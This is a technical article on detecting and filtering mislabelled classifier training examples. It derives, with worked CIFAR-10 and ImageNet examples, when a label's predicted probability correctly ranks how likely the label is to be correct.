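# Filtering Mislabelled Training Examples by the Probability That a Label Is Correct

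## Wrong labels in training data and the idea of filtering them

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes from a fixed list. It learns to do this from training examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, with a label naming its class. Some of those labels are wrong. Label filtering uses a classifier's predictions to find examples whose labels look wrong, removes them, and trains a new classifier on the rest.

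Most classifiers give each class a predicted probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. In a hypothetical example, an annotator has labelled a photograph of a truck as "automobile". The photograph comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, and at 32 by 32 pixels a truck can look like a car. A classifier might give the image a probability of 0.85 for truck, 0.12 for automobile and 0.03 for the other eight classes together. A filter would treat the recorded label as suspect because its probability is only 0.12. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had people relabel the CIFAR-10 training images and found that the annotators confused trucks and automobiles far more often than most other pairs.

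### Where wrong labels come from

Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, sort the causes of wrong labels into four groups: too little information to label reliably, mistakes by the labeller, classes that are partly a matter of judgement, and errors in recording or transmitting the data. Several of these occur in medicine. Experts reading electrocardiograms seldom agree on exactly where a signal pattern begins and ends. Brodley and Friedl (2011, first published 1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, add that a doctor may be unable to perform the test that would settle a diagnosis, so the recorded diagnosis is a guess.

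Automatic labelling also introduces errors, often because it takes a shortcut. In *Estimating a Kernel Fisher Discriminant in the Presence of Label Noise* (2001), Lawrence and Schölkopf wanted to train a classifier to tell sky pixels from other pixels. Marking pixels by hand is tedious, so they labelled each picture by whether it contained any sky and gave that label to all its pixels. The "not sky" labels were all correct, but a large share of the "sky" labels were wrong. Today the shortcut is often to have a language model assign the labels. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) reports an average error rate of about 40% for the labels that language models produced in its experiments, and 19% on AG News, a collection of news texts.

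Errors in human labels are easier to measure, because researchers can collect labels for images whose classes are already known. Wei and colleagues created CIFAR-10N by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Three different workers labelled each image. Judged against the original CIFAR-10 labels, a single worker's label was wrong for 17 to 18% of the images, and a majority vote among the three was wrong for 9.03%. The researchers also built a deliberately bad version, "worst", which uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one. Its error rate is 40.21%. If the three workers had erred independently, about 44% of the images would have received at least one wrong label. The lower observed rate suggests that workers tended, to a modest degree, to mislabel the same images.

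The second rate comes from ImageNet-1k, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated its validation images from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Some errors are obvious, such as a picture labelled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Others take an expert to identify. The team confirmed that a "Saharan horned viper" was really a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The error rate in ImageNet's training set may differ from the rate in these evaluation images.

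Estimates of the label error rate depend heavily on how people look for errors. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages of a document benchmark and put the rate at about 10.5%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports an average of 3.3% over ten test sets, but this is a lower bound because it counts only errors that an algorithm flagged and people then confirmed.

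### The procedure in four steps

1. Train a scoring model on the labelled data, wrong labels included.
2. Score each given label by the probability that the scoring model assigns to it.
3. Drop the examples with the lowest scores, either all those below a threshold or a fixed share of the data.
4. Train the final model on the examples that remain.

The scoring model and the final model may be the same kind or quite different. A small network that needs little compute can clean the data for a large one.

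Brodley and Friedl carry out the first two steps by splitting the training set into n parts, training a classifier on n − 1 of them, and using it to classify the part left out. They repeat this until every example has been classified (cross-validation), and tag an example as mislabelled when the predicted class differs from the given one. A probability can separate cases that this yes-or-no rule treats alike. If the scoring model gave the truck picture 0.50 for truck and 0.45 for automobile, the rule would discard it, just as it discards the picture with 0.85 and 0.12. A threshold of 0.2 on the given label's probability would keep the first and drop the second.

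A model trained on flawed labels can often find the flaws. Zeng and Martinez (2001), in *An algorithm for correcting mislabeled data*, explain that correct labels share regularities and reinforce one another during training, while scattered errors do not, so the correct majority shapes the model as long as the share of wrong labels is reasonably small (they suggest under 30%). This explanation depends on the errors being scattered. If annotators had called every pickup truck an automobile, the scoring model would learn that rule and give each of those labels a high probability. Brodley and Friedl warn that the same problem affects testing, because when one mechanism has labelled all the data, high cross-validated accuracy may only mean that the classifier has fitted the mechanism's errors.

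### Dropping, down-weighting and relabelling

The three ways to handle an example with a suspicious label are to remove it, reduce its weight or replace its label. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 62 training methods, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) put reweighting and relabelling in one group and the selection of correctly labelled examples in another.

Down-weighting keeps the example and its label but reduces its influence. Training normally minimises a sum of losses, one per example, each measuring how far the prediction is from the label. A weighted method multiplies each loss by a number w between 0 and 1. The truck picture might stay in the training set, still labelled as an automobile, with w = 0.12. Dropping is the special case in which every w is either 0 or 1. Weighting is still used. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity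 Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) applies it to names that language models have marked in text, where the errors include missed names, spurious names and names given the wrong type.

Relabelling corrects a picture's label, for example from "automobile" to "truck", and keeps the picture at full weight. Zeng and Martinez relabel gradually, starting each example with a probability of 0.95 on its given class and the remainder spread over the others. Training shifts these probabilities towards the network's output, and the label changes once another class becomes more probable than the original. They argue that correction suits small data sets, where discarding any example hurts.

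The drawback of relabelling is that it requires the correct label, whereas dropping an example requires only knowing that its current label is wrong. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) computed a replacement class for each example. For wrongly labelled examples, the replacement was the true class in 39 to 93% of cases, depending on the setting, with a median of 73%. A bad replacement can leave the data worse than before. In experiments reported in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, a competing correction method raised the error rate on AG News from 19% to 29.9%. That comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, which itself lowered the average error rate of language-model labels only from about 40% to about 32%.

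Dropping examples can fail in a different way, by removing too many correctly labelled examples along with the mislabelled ones, which Song and colleagues call over-cleaning.

### Notation, and two ways to measure a filter

The letter x stands for an input, y for its true label and ỹ ("y tilde") for its given label, the one on record. For the truck picture, y is truck and ỹ is automobile. Whoever runs the filter sees x and ỹ but never y. The letter h, for hypothesis, stands for one trained classifier that a learning method could produce. Training from another random starting point would give another h.

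The given-label probability is the probability that a classifier assigns to the label an example already carries. It is written p(ỹ|x), or p(ỹ|x, h) where the choice of classifier matters. In the truck case it is 0.12. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) call it self-confidence in *Confident Learning*. Ideally, a filter would use the correctness probability, P(y = ỹ | x, ỹ), which is the probability that the given label is the true one, given both the picture and the label. The two can differ because the label is itself evidence. If annotators are nearly always right, an annotator's choice of "automobile" should make that label more likely to be correct, even when the classifier favours "truck".

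A transition matrix describes how often annotators turn each true class into each given label. Its entry T_ij is P(ỹ = j | y = i), the probability that an example of true class i receives label j. For two classes it is a small table, here with illustrative numbers:

| True label y | Given label ỹ: automobile | Given label ỹ: truck |
|---|---|---|
| automobile | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| truck | 0.30 | 0.70 |

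Each row adds up to 1. The numbers are skewed towards "automobile" because Wei and colleagues saw annotators prefer that label to "truck". *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) and some other papers put the given label's index first, so it helps to check the order of the indices. A single table also gives the same probabilities for a sharp photograph and a blurred one. In a more general version, T(x), the probabilities can vary from picture to picture.

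Suppose a data set holds 1,000 automobiles and 1,000 trucks. Annotators who follow the table label 900 automobiles and 300 trucks as "automobile", so 300 of the 1,200 "automobile" labels (25%) are wrong. Of the 800 "truck" labels, 100 (12.5%) are wrong. In total, 400 of the 2,000 labels (20%) are wrong.

A filter drops 500 of these 2,000 examples, and 300 of the 500 have wrong labels. Its precision, the share of dropped labels that are wrong, is 300/500, or 60%. Its recall, the share of wrong labels that it drops, is 300/400, or 75%. The remaining 1,500 examples contain 100 wrong labels, so the error rate has fallen from 20% to about 7%, but the filter has also dropped 200 correctly labelled examples. Brodley and Friedl describe this trade-off in terms of two errors, discarding a correct example and keeping a wrong one.

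Li and colleagues give an identity in which the share of examples flagged equals the true error rate times recall divided by precision. In the example, that is 0.20 × 0.75 / 0.60 = 0.25, or 500 out of 2,000. If precision and recall are equal, a filter drops exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels, even when both are low and it picks badly.

### Wrong labels and unusual examples

Another common cause of low scores is that an example is unusual. A photo of a truck from directly above, correctly labelled "truck", may get a given-label probability of 0.12 because the scoring model was trained on few trucks from that angle. Brodley and Friedl call such cases exceptions. They are often worth keeping, since a final model trained without any photos of trucks from above is unlikely to recognise one.

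Conversely, Frénay and Verleysen point out that a mislabelled example need not look unusual. When two classes are equally likely for an example, a wrong label is as plausible as the right one, and no score computed from the image will reveal the error.

The share of errors due to each of the two causes depends on how many models fail. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new ImageNet annotations to examine images that classifiers get wrong. Of the images that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassifies, 28% have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Of those that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison misclassify, 61% have a wrong label. Only 11% of this second group are purely hard cases, meaning correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no model names a class that is present. Failure by one network is therefore weak evidence of a wrong label,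 while unanimous failure is much stronger evidence but far from proof.

Most of the rest of that group, 26%, have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one class in a third of all ImageNet validation images, such as a computer mouse beside a keyboard on a desk. The MIT lecture notes *Label Errors and Confident Learning* distinguish true label errors from such images and from cases where classes overlap by definition, such as "bathtub" and "tub". The notation above assumes exactly one true label per example, which is a simplification for these images. If a filter drops one of them, it is not quite accurate to say that it made a mistake or that it found a label error.

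### A short history

The idea of filtering out mislabelled examples predates the dominance of neural networks. In 1972 Wilson removed every example whose label differed from the majority label of its three nearest neighbours, then classified new cases by their single nearest neighbour among the remaining examples. Brodley and Friedl generalised this, in papers from 1996 onwards, to a filter that works with any learning algorithm or with several at once. When it uses several, the filter removes an example if a majority of the classifiers, or in a stricter version all of them, predict a different label.

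In 2001, Lawrence and Schölkopf proposed a statistical method that treats the true label as a hidden variable and describes the errors with a two-class transition matrix. It estimates the error probabilities and the classifier together, alternating between computing the probability of each possible true label and refitting the model to those probabilities. In one test, they made one class four times as common as the other and flipped a fifth of the labels at random, so that half of the examples labelled as the rarer class were mislabelled. The algorithm estimated that share at 41% from 200 examples and 51% from 20,000.

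Zeng and Martinez first worked on relabelling, then turned to removal in *A noise filtering method using neural networks* (2003), which uses multi-layer networks to identify mislabelled examples. Smith and Martinez evaluated removing misclassified examples before training in *An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks* (2013). In 2019, Northcutt and colleagues introduced confident learning, which uses predicted probabilities to estimate how many examples of each true class carry each given label. They released the method as the open-source package cleanlab.

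## Deriving the probability that a label is correct

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, connects the correctness probability that a filter needs with the given-label probability that a scoring model supplies. The picture x makes some classes more plausible than others, and the recorded label ỹ is the new evidence:

P(y = ỹ | x, ỹ) = P(ỹ | y = ỹ, x) × P(y = ỹ | x) / [ Σ_k P(ỹ | y = k, x) × P(y = k | x) ]

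The sum runs over all classes k. The factor P(y = k | x) is the clean probability, meaning the probability that k is the true class given only the picture. An ideal classifier trained on flawless labels would output this probability, which can be well below 1 if the picture is blurred. The factor P(ỹ | y = k, x) is the probability that annotators record this label when the true class is k. It is an entry of the general version of the transition matrix, which may vary from picture to picture. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) calls it the "noise transition distribution".

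The numerator is the probability that the picture shows the labelled class and the annotators recorded that class, which is the only way the label can be correct. The denominator adds up the probabilities of all the ways the picture could have received this label, correctly or not, so it equals the given-label probability, p(ỹ|x). Filters that use p(ỹ|x) as their score are therefore using the denominator as a stand-in for the whole fraction.

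A picture may be so blurred that it is equally likely to show an automobile or a truck. In the transition matrix from the previous section, annotators call 10% of automobiles trucks and 30% of trucks automobiles.

| | Label "automobile" | Label "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Label arises correctly | 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Label arises by mistake | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
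| Given-label probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Correctness probability | 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875 |

The "truck" label gets the lower score and is nevertheless the safer of the two, because annotators seldom write "truck" on a car.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, use the same rule to repair labels. For each suspicious example, their system, Relabeler, picks the class k with the largest product P(y = k | x) × P(ỹ | y = k, x). They can leave out the denominator because it is the same for every candidate class, whereas a filter needs it to compare one example with another. They train a separate network for each factor, and the one for annotators' errors learns from errors that Relabeler simulates. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels corrupted, the error rate fell to 7.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100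 classes, only 46% of the changed labels were correct, and 34% of all labels were still wrong afterwards. These figures also depend on how well an earlier stage identified the suspicious examples, so they do not isolate the contribution of Bayes' rule.

### Generative and discriminative factorisations

Bayes' rule needs a model of how x, y and ỹ go together. Lawrence and Schölkopf wrote their joint distribution as

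p(x, y, ỹ) = p(ỹ|y) × p(x|y) × p(y)

This generative model describes how the data arise. A true class y occurs with frequency p(y), an example of that class has features x with density p(x|y), and the annotator assigns it the label ỹ with a probability given by the table p(ỹ|y). Since p(ỹ|y) does not include x, the model assumes class-conditional noise, in which the error rates depend only on the true class.

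The true class frequencies p(y) are awkward to estimate because nobody sees the true labels. Lawrence and Schölkopf therefore replaced p(ỹ|y)p(y) with the equivalent p(y|ỹ)p(ỹ), in which p(ỹ) is a simple count of the recorded labels. The two tables can look very different. In their test with a fifth of all labels flipped, half of the labels naming the rarer class were wrong, but only about 6% of those naming the common one. With this version the correctness probability of a label j becomes

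P(y = j | x, ỹ = j) = p(x | y = j) × P(y = j | ỹ = j) / [ Σ_k p(x | y = k) × P(y = k | ỹ = j) ]

To compute this, their algorithm needs the distribution of examples in each class, p(x|y), which they modelled with Gaussian (bell-shaped) densities. They warn that if the real densities have another shape, the model will over- or underestimate the noise. In a test on handwritten zeros and ones, a more flexible version was almost unaffected by flipped labels up to a rate of about 44%. However, the ordinary classifier, which ignores label noise, did slightly better when up to about 30% of labels were flipped.

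Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, apply the generative idea to neural networks for medical images. They fit a Gaussian to each of two classes, using the features that a trained network computes just before its output layer. They reason that the output layer itself is more prone to fit wrong labels. They flag a label when the density of the features under the other class, divided by the density under the given class, exceeds a threshold. This threshold takes the place of the transition matrix. By the formula above, if 10% of the labels naming a class are wrong, one of those labels is more likely wrong than right only when the density ratio exceeds 0.9/0.1 = 9.

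Smith and Martinez chose a discriminative model, which predicts classes from features and leaves the distribution of the features alone:

p(x, y, ỹ) = p(ỹ|x, y) × p(y|x) × p(x)

They did not need the full joint distribution for classification, and they cite evidence that discriminative models classify better. The factorisation also has the advantage of holding for any joint distribution, because it only splits the joint probability into successive conditional ones. It therefore allows labelling errors that depend on the picture as well as on its class. Dividing the factorisation by p(x)p(ỹ|x) gives Bayes' rule for the probability that a label is correct.

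### A product that is not a posterior

Smith and Martinez did not take that route. In their 2013 evaluation they wrote the probability of the true label, for one trained classifier h, as

p(y | ỹ, x, h) = p(y | ỹ, h) × p(ỹ | x, h)

The identity P(y, ỹ | x) = P(y | ỹ, x) × P(ỹ | x) always holds. If the true label is independent of the picture once the given label is known, then P(y | ỹ, x) equals P(y | ỹ), and the identity has the same right-hand side as the paper's equation. That product is therefore the joint probability of the two labels, and it must be divided by P(ỹ | x) to give the posterior. The result is P(y | ỹ), which does not depend on x. The assumption that lets us interpret the product thus makes the picture irrelevant, and every label "automobile" would be equally suspect.

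The product also fails a numerical check. In the previous section's example of 1,000 automobiles and 1,000 trucks, 75% of the "automobile" labels are correct. If a picture shows an unmistakable automobile, annotators label it "automobile" with probability 0.90, and that label is certainly correct. The product puts the probability that it is correct at only 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. For truck, the other possible true class, it gives 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. These add up to 0.90, but the probabilities of all possible true classes must add up to 1.

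Smith and Martinez do not compute the product, because p(y | ỹ, h) is unknown. They assume that the trained classifier already represents p(y | ỹ, h), so they replace the whole expression with p(ỹ | x, h), the given-label probability. They reason that the classifier can model whether some classes are more likely than others given an observed label, and that otherwise all classes count as equally likely.

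The classifier is trained only on x and ỹ, and different patterns of annotator error can produce the same output. The output alone therefore cannot determine the probability that a label is correct. Suppose that, for the truck picture labelled "automobile", the classifier's probabilities of 0.85 for truck and 0.12 for automobile exactly match the distribution of recorded labels. If annotators make no errors, every label is correct, however low the classifier's probability for it. If they get 3% of all labels wrong and spread the errors evenly over the classes, the label "automobile" is correct with probability 0.98, by Bayes' rule. If they instead mistake 10% of trucks for automobiles and 10% of automobiles for trucks, and make no other errors, the probability is 0.22.

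Later papers change the derivation. *Becoming More Robust to Label Noise with Classifier Diversity* (Smith and Martinez, 2014) leaves out the hidden true label and uses the probability of the recorded label directly as the measure of noise. *Reducing the Effects of Detrimental Instances* (2014) reintroduces the true label but now estimates p(y|x), which it again approximates by p(ỹ|x, h). *The robustness of majority voting compared to filtering misclassified instances* (Smith and Martinez, 2016) restores the disputed product and multiplies it by p(h), the probability of the classifier itself. That factor is the same for every example, so it cannot make the equation correct. All these versions produce the same kind of score, apart from how they average it over several classifiers, and the experiments test that score whether or not the derivation holds.

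### When the score puts labels in the right order

The score needs another justification, and a good one exists for some kinds of noise. A filter that drops a fixed share of the data works as intended if labels with lower scores are always less likely to be correct, even if the scores aren't exact probabilities.

Suppose there are two classes and annotators flip 20% of the labels in each. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a label is correct are the clean odds of its class multiplied by 0.8/0.2 = 4, because annotators are four times as likely to write the correct label as the wrong one.

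| Clean probability of the given class | Given-label probability | Correctness probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31 |

The score ranks labels in the same order as the probability that they are correct, but the two values are far apart. In the middle row, the picture gives no help, yet the label is correct with probability 0.80 because annotators are right 80% of the time. A label is equally likely to be correct or wrong when its clean probability is 0.2. Correct and mistaken labelling then each contribute 0.16, giving a score of 0.32. With two classes, Brodley and Friedl's rule of dropping every misclassified example is equivalent to a cut at 0.5, so it discards all the labels that score between 0.32 and 0.5, most of which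 are correct. The number of correct labels lost this way depends on how many examples are ambiguous. If every picture had a clean probability of 0 or 1, the only possible scores would be 0.2 and 0.8, and any cut between them would work equally well.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels*, proved that a low given-label probability signals an incorrect label, with a threshold of 0.5 when flip rates are equal. Their threshold differs from the figure of 0.32 because they define the correct label as the class that an ideal classifier would choose from x. Suppose the given class has a clean probability of 0.4. Its score is 0.44, and the other class is more likely, so by their definition the label is incorrect. But the probability that it is the true label is still (0.8 × 0.4)/0.44, or 0.73. Their definition suits someone who wants a classifier that predicts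 the most likely class, whereas someone checking records for mistakes wants the true label.

When the two flip rates may differ, Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at (1 − d)/2, where d is the difference between the rates. If the scoring model estimates p(ỹ|x) perfectly, a label scoring below this threshold never agrees with the ideal classifier. If its estimates are off by at most a small ε, the chance of agreement stays below a bound that shrinks with ε, provided that few examples lie close to the boundary between the classes. On CIFAR-10, using a network trained on the original labels as a stand-in for the ideal classifier, they found that the bound was nearly proportional to ε and the actual chance was close to zero. This supports treating low scores as a warning sign, though CIFAR-10 images are mostly unambiguous to such a network and the label errors were artificial.

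Behind these results is a straight line. Gish, Silovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks*, write γ₁ for the rate at which class 1 becomes label 0 and γ₀ for the rate in the other direction, which gives

P(ỹ = 1 | x) = (1 − γ₁ − γ₀) × P(y = 1 | x) + γ₀

The line rises as long as the two flip rates add up to less than 1. A perfect model of the recorded labels could therefore make the same decisions as a perfect model of the true ones, even with 49% of the labels flipped in each direction. But converting a given-label probability into a clean one multiplies any estimation error by 1/(1 − γ₁ − γ₀), which is 1.7 at flip rates of 20% and 50 at 49%. A filter is especially sensitive to errors in low scores. In the example above, a model that returns 0.29 instead of 0.26 raises the estimated probability that the label is correct from 0.31 to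 0.41.

If the two flip rates differ, the threshold at which the ideal classifier switches classes also moves, to (1 − γ₁ + γ₀)/2. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses such a shifted threshold. The method estimates the flip rates from a small audited data set and the given-label probabilities from a large noisy one. It then assigns labels only to examples whose probability is clearly above or below the threshold, and leaves the rest to experts or a later training step.

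The argument for symmetric noise carries over to any number of classes K. Let r be the flip rate, and let wrong labels fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes, so that each receives a = r/(K − 1). If p is the clean probability of the given class, the score s and the correctness probability c are

s = (1 − r)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − r − a)p

c = (1 − r)p / s = [(1 − r) / (1 − r − a)] × (1 − a/s)

Solving the first line for p gives the last expression. When 1 − r − a is positive, c rises with s. The constants are the same for every class, so ranking examples by s also ranks them by c, even when their labels differ. The condition that 1 − r − a is positive is equivalent to r < (K − 1)/K, which means a flip rate below 50% for two classes and below 90% for ten. At exactly 90% with ten classes, a truck is as likely to receive any one label as any other, so the labels carry no information. The threshold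 on s at which c = 1/2 depends strongly on K. At a flip rate of 20%, it falls from 0.32 with two classes to about 0.04 with ten, because a mistake then has only a one in nine chance of producing any particular wrong label.

Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, arrive at the same bound by analysing training. They prove that symmetric noise below this bound does not change the accuracy of the ideally trained classifier, even with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Actual networks fall well short of this ideal. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, a standard network trained with that loss reached 86.3% accuracy with 20% symmetric noise but only 59.3% with 80%, although 80% is below the bound for ten classes. The ranking result has the same limitation because it concerns the true p(ỹ|x), which a network may estimate poorly.

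### When the score reverses the order

Lawrence and Schölkopf's sky photographs are a natural example of one-way noise because only the "sky" labels could be wrong. Suppose that 40% of the not-sky pixels are labelled "sky" and that no sky pixels are labelled "not sky".

A pixel labelled "not sky" whose clean probability of being not sky is 0.3 has a score of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Its label is certainly right, since no sky pixel receives that label. Another pixel, labelled "sky" with a clean probability of 0.4 for sky, has a score of 1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64, and its label is right with probability 0.4/0.64 = 0.625. A filter that removes the lowest scores first would drop the first pixel before the second, even though the first label is certain to be right. Zheng and colleagues' threshold for these flip rates is 0.3, so the first pixel's score also falls below it. Its label is incorrect in their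 sense, because "sky" is the better guess from the pixel alone. In the original experiment, Lawrence and Schölkopf's two classifiers that modelled the one-way errors reached 98.2% and 99.1% of the accuracy of counterparts trained on hand-labelled pixels.

With two classes and fixed flip rates that add up to less than 1, the reversals occur only between examples with different labels. Among the pixels labelled "sky", a lower score still means a less trustworthy label, and the pixels labelled "not sky" are all equally safe. Ranking each label's examples separately would therefore avoid the problem, but it wouldn't determine how many to drop from each group.

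With more than two classes, the score can misrank even examples that share a label. Suppose annotators label 90% of automobiles correctly, call 10% of trucks automobiles and never call a frog an automobile. Two pictures are labelled "automobile", and each has a clean probability of 0.1 for that class. The remaining 0.9 is on truck for the first picture and on frog for the second. The first picture scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and its label is right with probability 0.5. The second scores only 0.09, although its label is certainly right. The score ranks examples with the same label reliably if all the other classes are equally likely to receive that label by mistake. It ranks all examples together reliably if this rate is also the same for every label, which means the noise is symmetric.

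These conditions assume that the flip rates are the same for every picture. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, showed that the equation of Gish and colleagues also holds when the rates depend on x. They also proved that if errors become more frequent as examples become more ambiguous (plus a technical condition on the difference between the two flip rates), P(ỹ = 1 | x) sorts examples in the same order as P(y = 1 | x). This result supports ranking examples by class, but it does not extend to ranking them by the probability that their labels are correct. Suppose one example has a clean probability of 0.1 for its given class and a flip rate of 1% in either direction, while a more ambiguous one has 0.4 and a flip rate of 40%. Their probabilities of receiving the given label are 0.108 and 0.48, in the same order as the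 clean probabilities. The probabilities that those labels are correct are 0.92 and 0.50, in the opposite order, because annotators rarely mislabel the first example.

One can also estimate the correctness probability from the scores alone, without either factor of Bayes' rule. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* uses the classifier's highest class probability for a word as the score. It fits two overlapping distributions to these scores, treats one as the correct labels and the other as the wrong ones, and sets the threshold where a label is equally likely to belong to either. This can correct a badly placed threshold, such as 0.5 where 0.32 would be right, but it doesn't help when wrong labels score higher than correct ones, because it still counts every label above the threshold as correct and every label below it as wrong.

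## What has to be assumed about how labels go wrong

A low score can be strong evidence of a wrong label or no evidence, depending on the pattern of annotator errors. Every filter therefore relies on an assumption about that pattern, even if nobody states it. Frénay and Verleysen group the patterns by what the errors depend on: nothing, the true class, or the example itself.

### Three kinds of label noise

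Uniform noise, called symmetric noise in the previous section, affects every label at the same rate, and a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other classes. The flip rate is therefore its only parameter. Wei and colleagues associate this noise with workers who maliciously assign labels at random, and keyboard slips might come close to it.

Confident learning assumes class-conditional noise, in which the error rates depend on the true class but are the same for every example of that class. One transition matrix therefore describes all the error rates, and with ten classes it has 90 unknown entries, nine in each row. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, mention medical studies that use one test for patients and another for the comparison group, which can give the two groups different error rates. Patrini, Rozza and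 colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, give the example of two dog breeds that a lay annotator may be unable to tell apart in any photograph.

Instance-dependent noise is the most general kind, since the matrix can differ from one example to the next. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produce it deliberately by degrading images and letting a pool of classifiers label the results. As the contrast falls, the fur and snout of a photographed dog disappear, leaving a silhouette that could be a black cat's. As speckles close the open top of a handwritten 4, it begins to look like a 9. With ten classes, the matrix has 90 unknown numbers for each picture, and most data sets have only one label per picture from which to estimate them.

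The kind of label noise can matter as much as the amount. Islam and colleagues found that two popular training methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some degraded images in ways they did not when fallible raters made errors at a comparable rate.

### Why the labels alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose a perfect model of the recorded labels gives a picture a probability of 0.74 for "automobile". The picture may have a clean probability of 0.9 of showing an automobile, with annotators flipping 20% of labels in each direction, as in an example from the previous section. Or annotators may never make mistakes, and the picture may be more ambiguous, with a clean probability of 0.74. The difference matters most if the picture is labelled "truck", which the model gives a probability of 0.26. That label is correct with probability 0.31 under the first explanation and probability 1 under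 the second.

Collecting more examples doesn't reveal how often labels are flipped. If the probability of the label "automobile" in a two-class data set always lies between 0.2 and 0.8, subtracting 0.2 from each probability and dividing by 0.6 gives a valid set of clean probabilities. Flipping 20% of the clean labels at random then reproduces the original probabilities. The data fit equally well if the original probabilities were already clean and no labels were flipped. An infinite sample would determine p(ỹ|x) exactly but still couldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

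With two classes, the noisy labels alone can't establish which class is which. Annotators who are right 80% of the time produce the same labels as annotators who are wrong 80% of the time on pictures whose true classes are all swapped. Novello and Tonello, like most researchers who study two-class noise, rule out the second case by assuming that the two flip rates add up to less than 1.

With that assumption, the records rule out some explanations. If annotators call 20% of all trucks automobiles, no picture can have a probability below 0.20 for the label "automobile". The lowest such probability in the data is therefore an upper bound on that flip rate. Under class-conditional noise, a bound found from one picture applies to all of them, and it becomes an estimate of the flip rate if at least one picture has a probability equal to that rate.

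### Anchor points and the transition matrix

A picture that certainly belongs to one class reaches the ceiling and is called an anchor point. If a picture is unmistakably a truck, every "automobile" label on it is an error, so the probability of that label is the rate at which annotators call trucks automobiles.

Patrini and colleagues prove this for any number of classes. Their theorem assumes that each class i has an anchor point x̄ᵢ, with P(y = i | x̄ᵢ) = 1, and that the network models the recorded labels accurately. In general, the probability of label j is a sum over the possible true classes:

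P(ỹ = j | x) = Σ_k T_kj × P(y = k | x)

At the anchor point, every term except k = i is zero, which leaves T_ij = P(ỹ = j | x̄ᵢ). The network's output for that one picture therefore gives row i of the matrix.

The anchor points can be found automatically. Patrini and colleagues train a network on the recorded labels, then use the picture with the highest predicted probability of label i as the anchor for class i. In most of their experiments, they use the picture at the 97th percentile instead. The search doesn't use the pictures' labels, so it can also run on unlabelled pictures from the same source.

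Inverting the matrix then recovers the clean probabilities. For the earlier table, in which annotators mislabel 10% of automobiles and 30% of trucks, this amounts to

P(y = automobile | x) = [P(ỹ = automobile | x) − 0.30] / 0.60

If the scoring model gives the label "automobile" a probability of 0.48, the clean probability is 0.30. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is then 0.90 × 0.30 / 0.48 = 0.56.

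Patrini and colleagues use the matrix to correct training rather than to filter examples. Their "forward" correction multiplies the network's class probabilities by the matrix before comparing them with the recorded labels. The network can then learn to predict true classes while the matrix accounts for the annotators' mistakes. They tested it with artificial class-conditional noise, running each experiment once. In CIFAR-10 they flipped the labels of five classes, for example from truck to automobile. In CIFAR-100 they flipped each class into the next one within its group of five related classes, and the last into the first.

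| Test accuracy (%) | No correction | Estimated matrix | True matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% flipped | 85.0 | 87.0 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% flipped | 57.6 | 74.8 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% flipped | 63.5 | 64.2 | 68.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% flipped | 17.1 | 15.9 | 68.4 |

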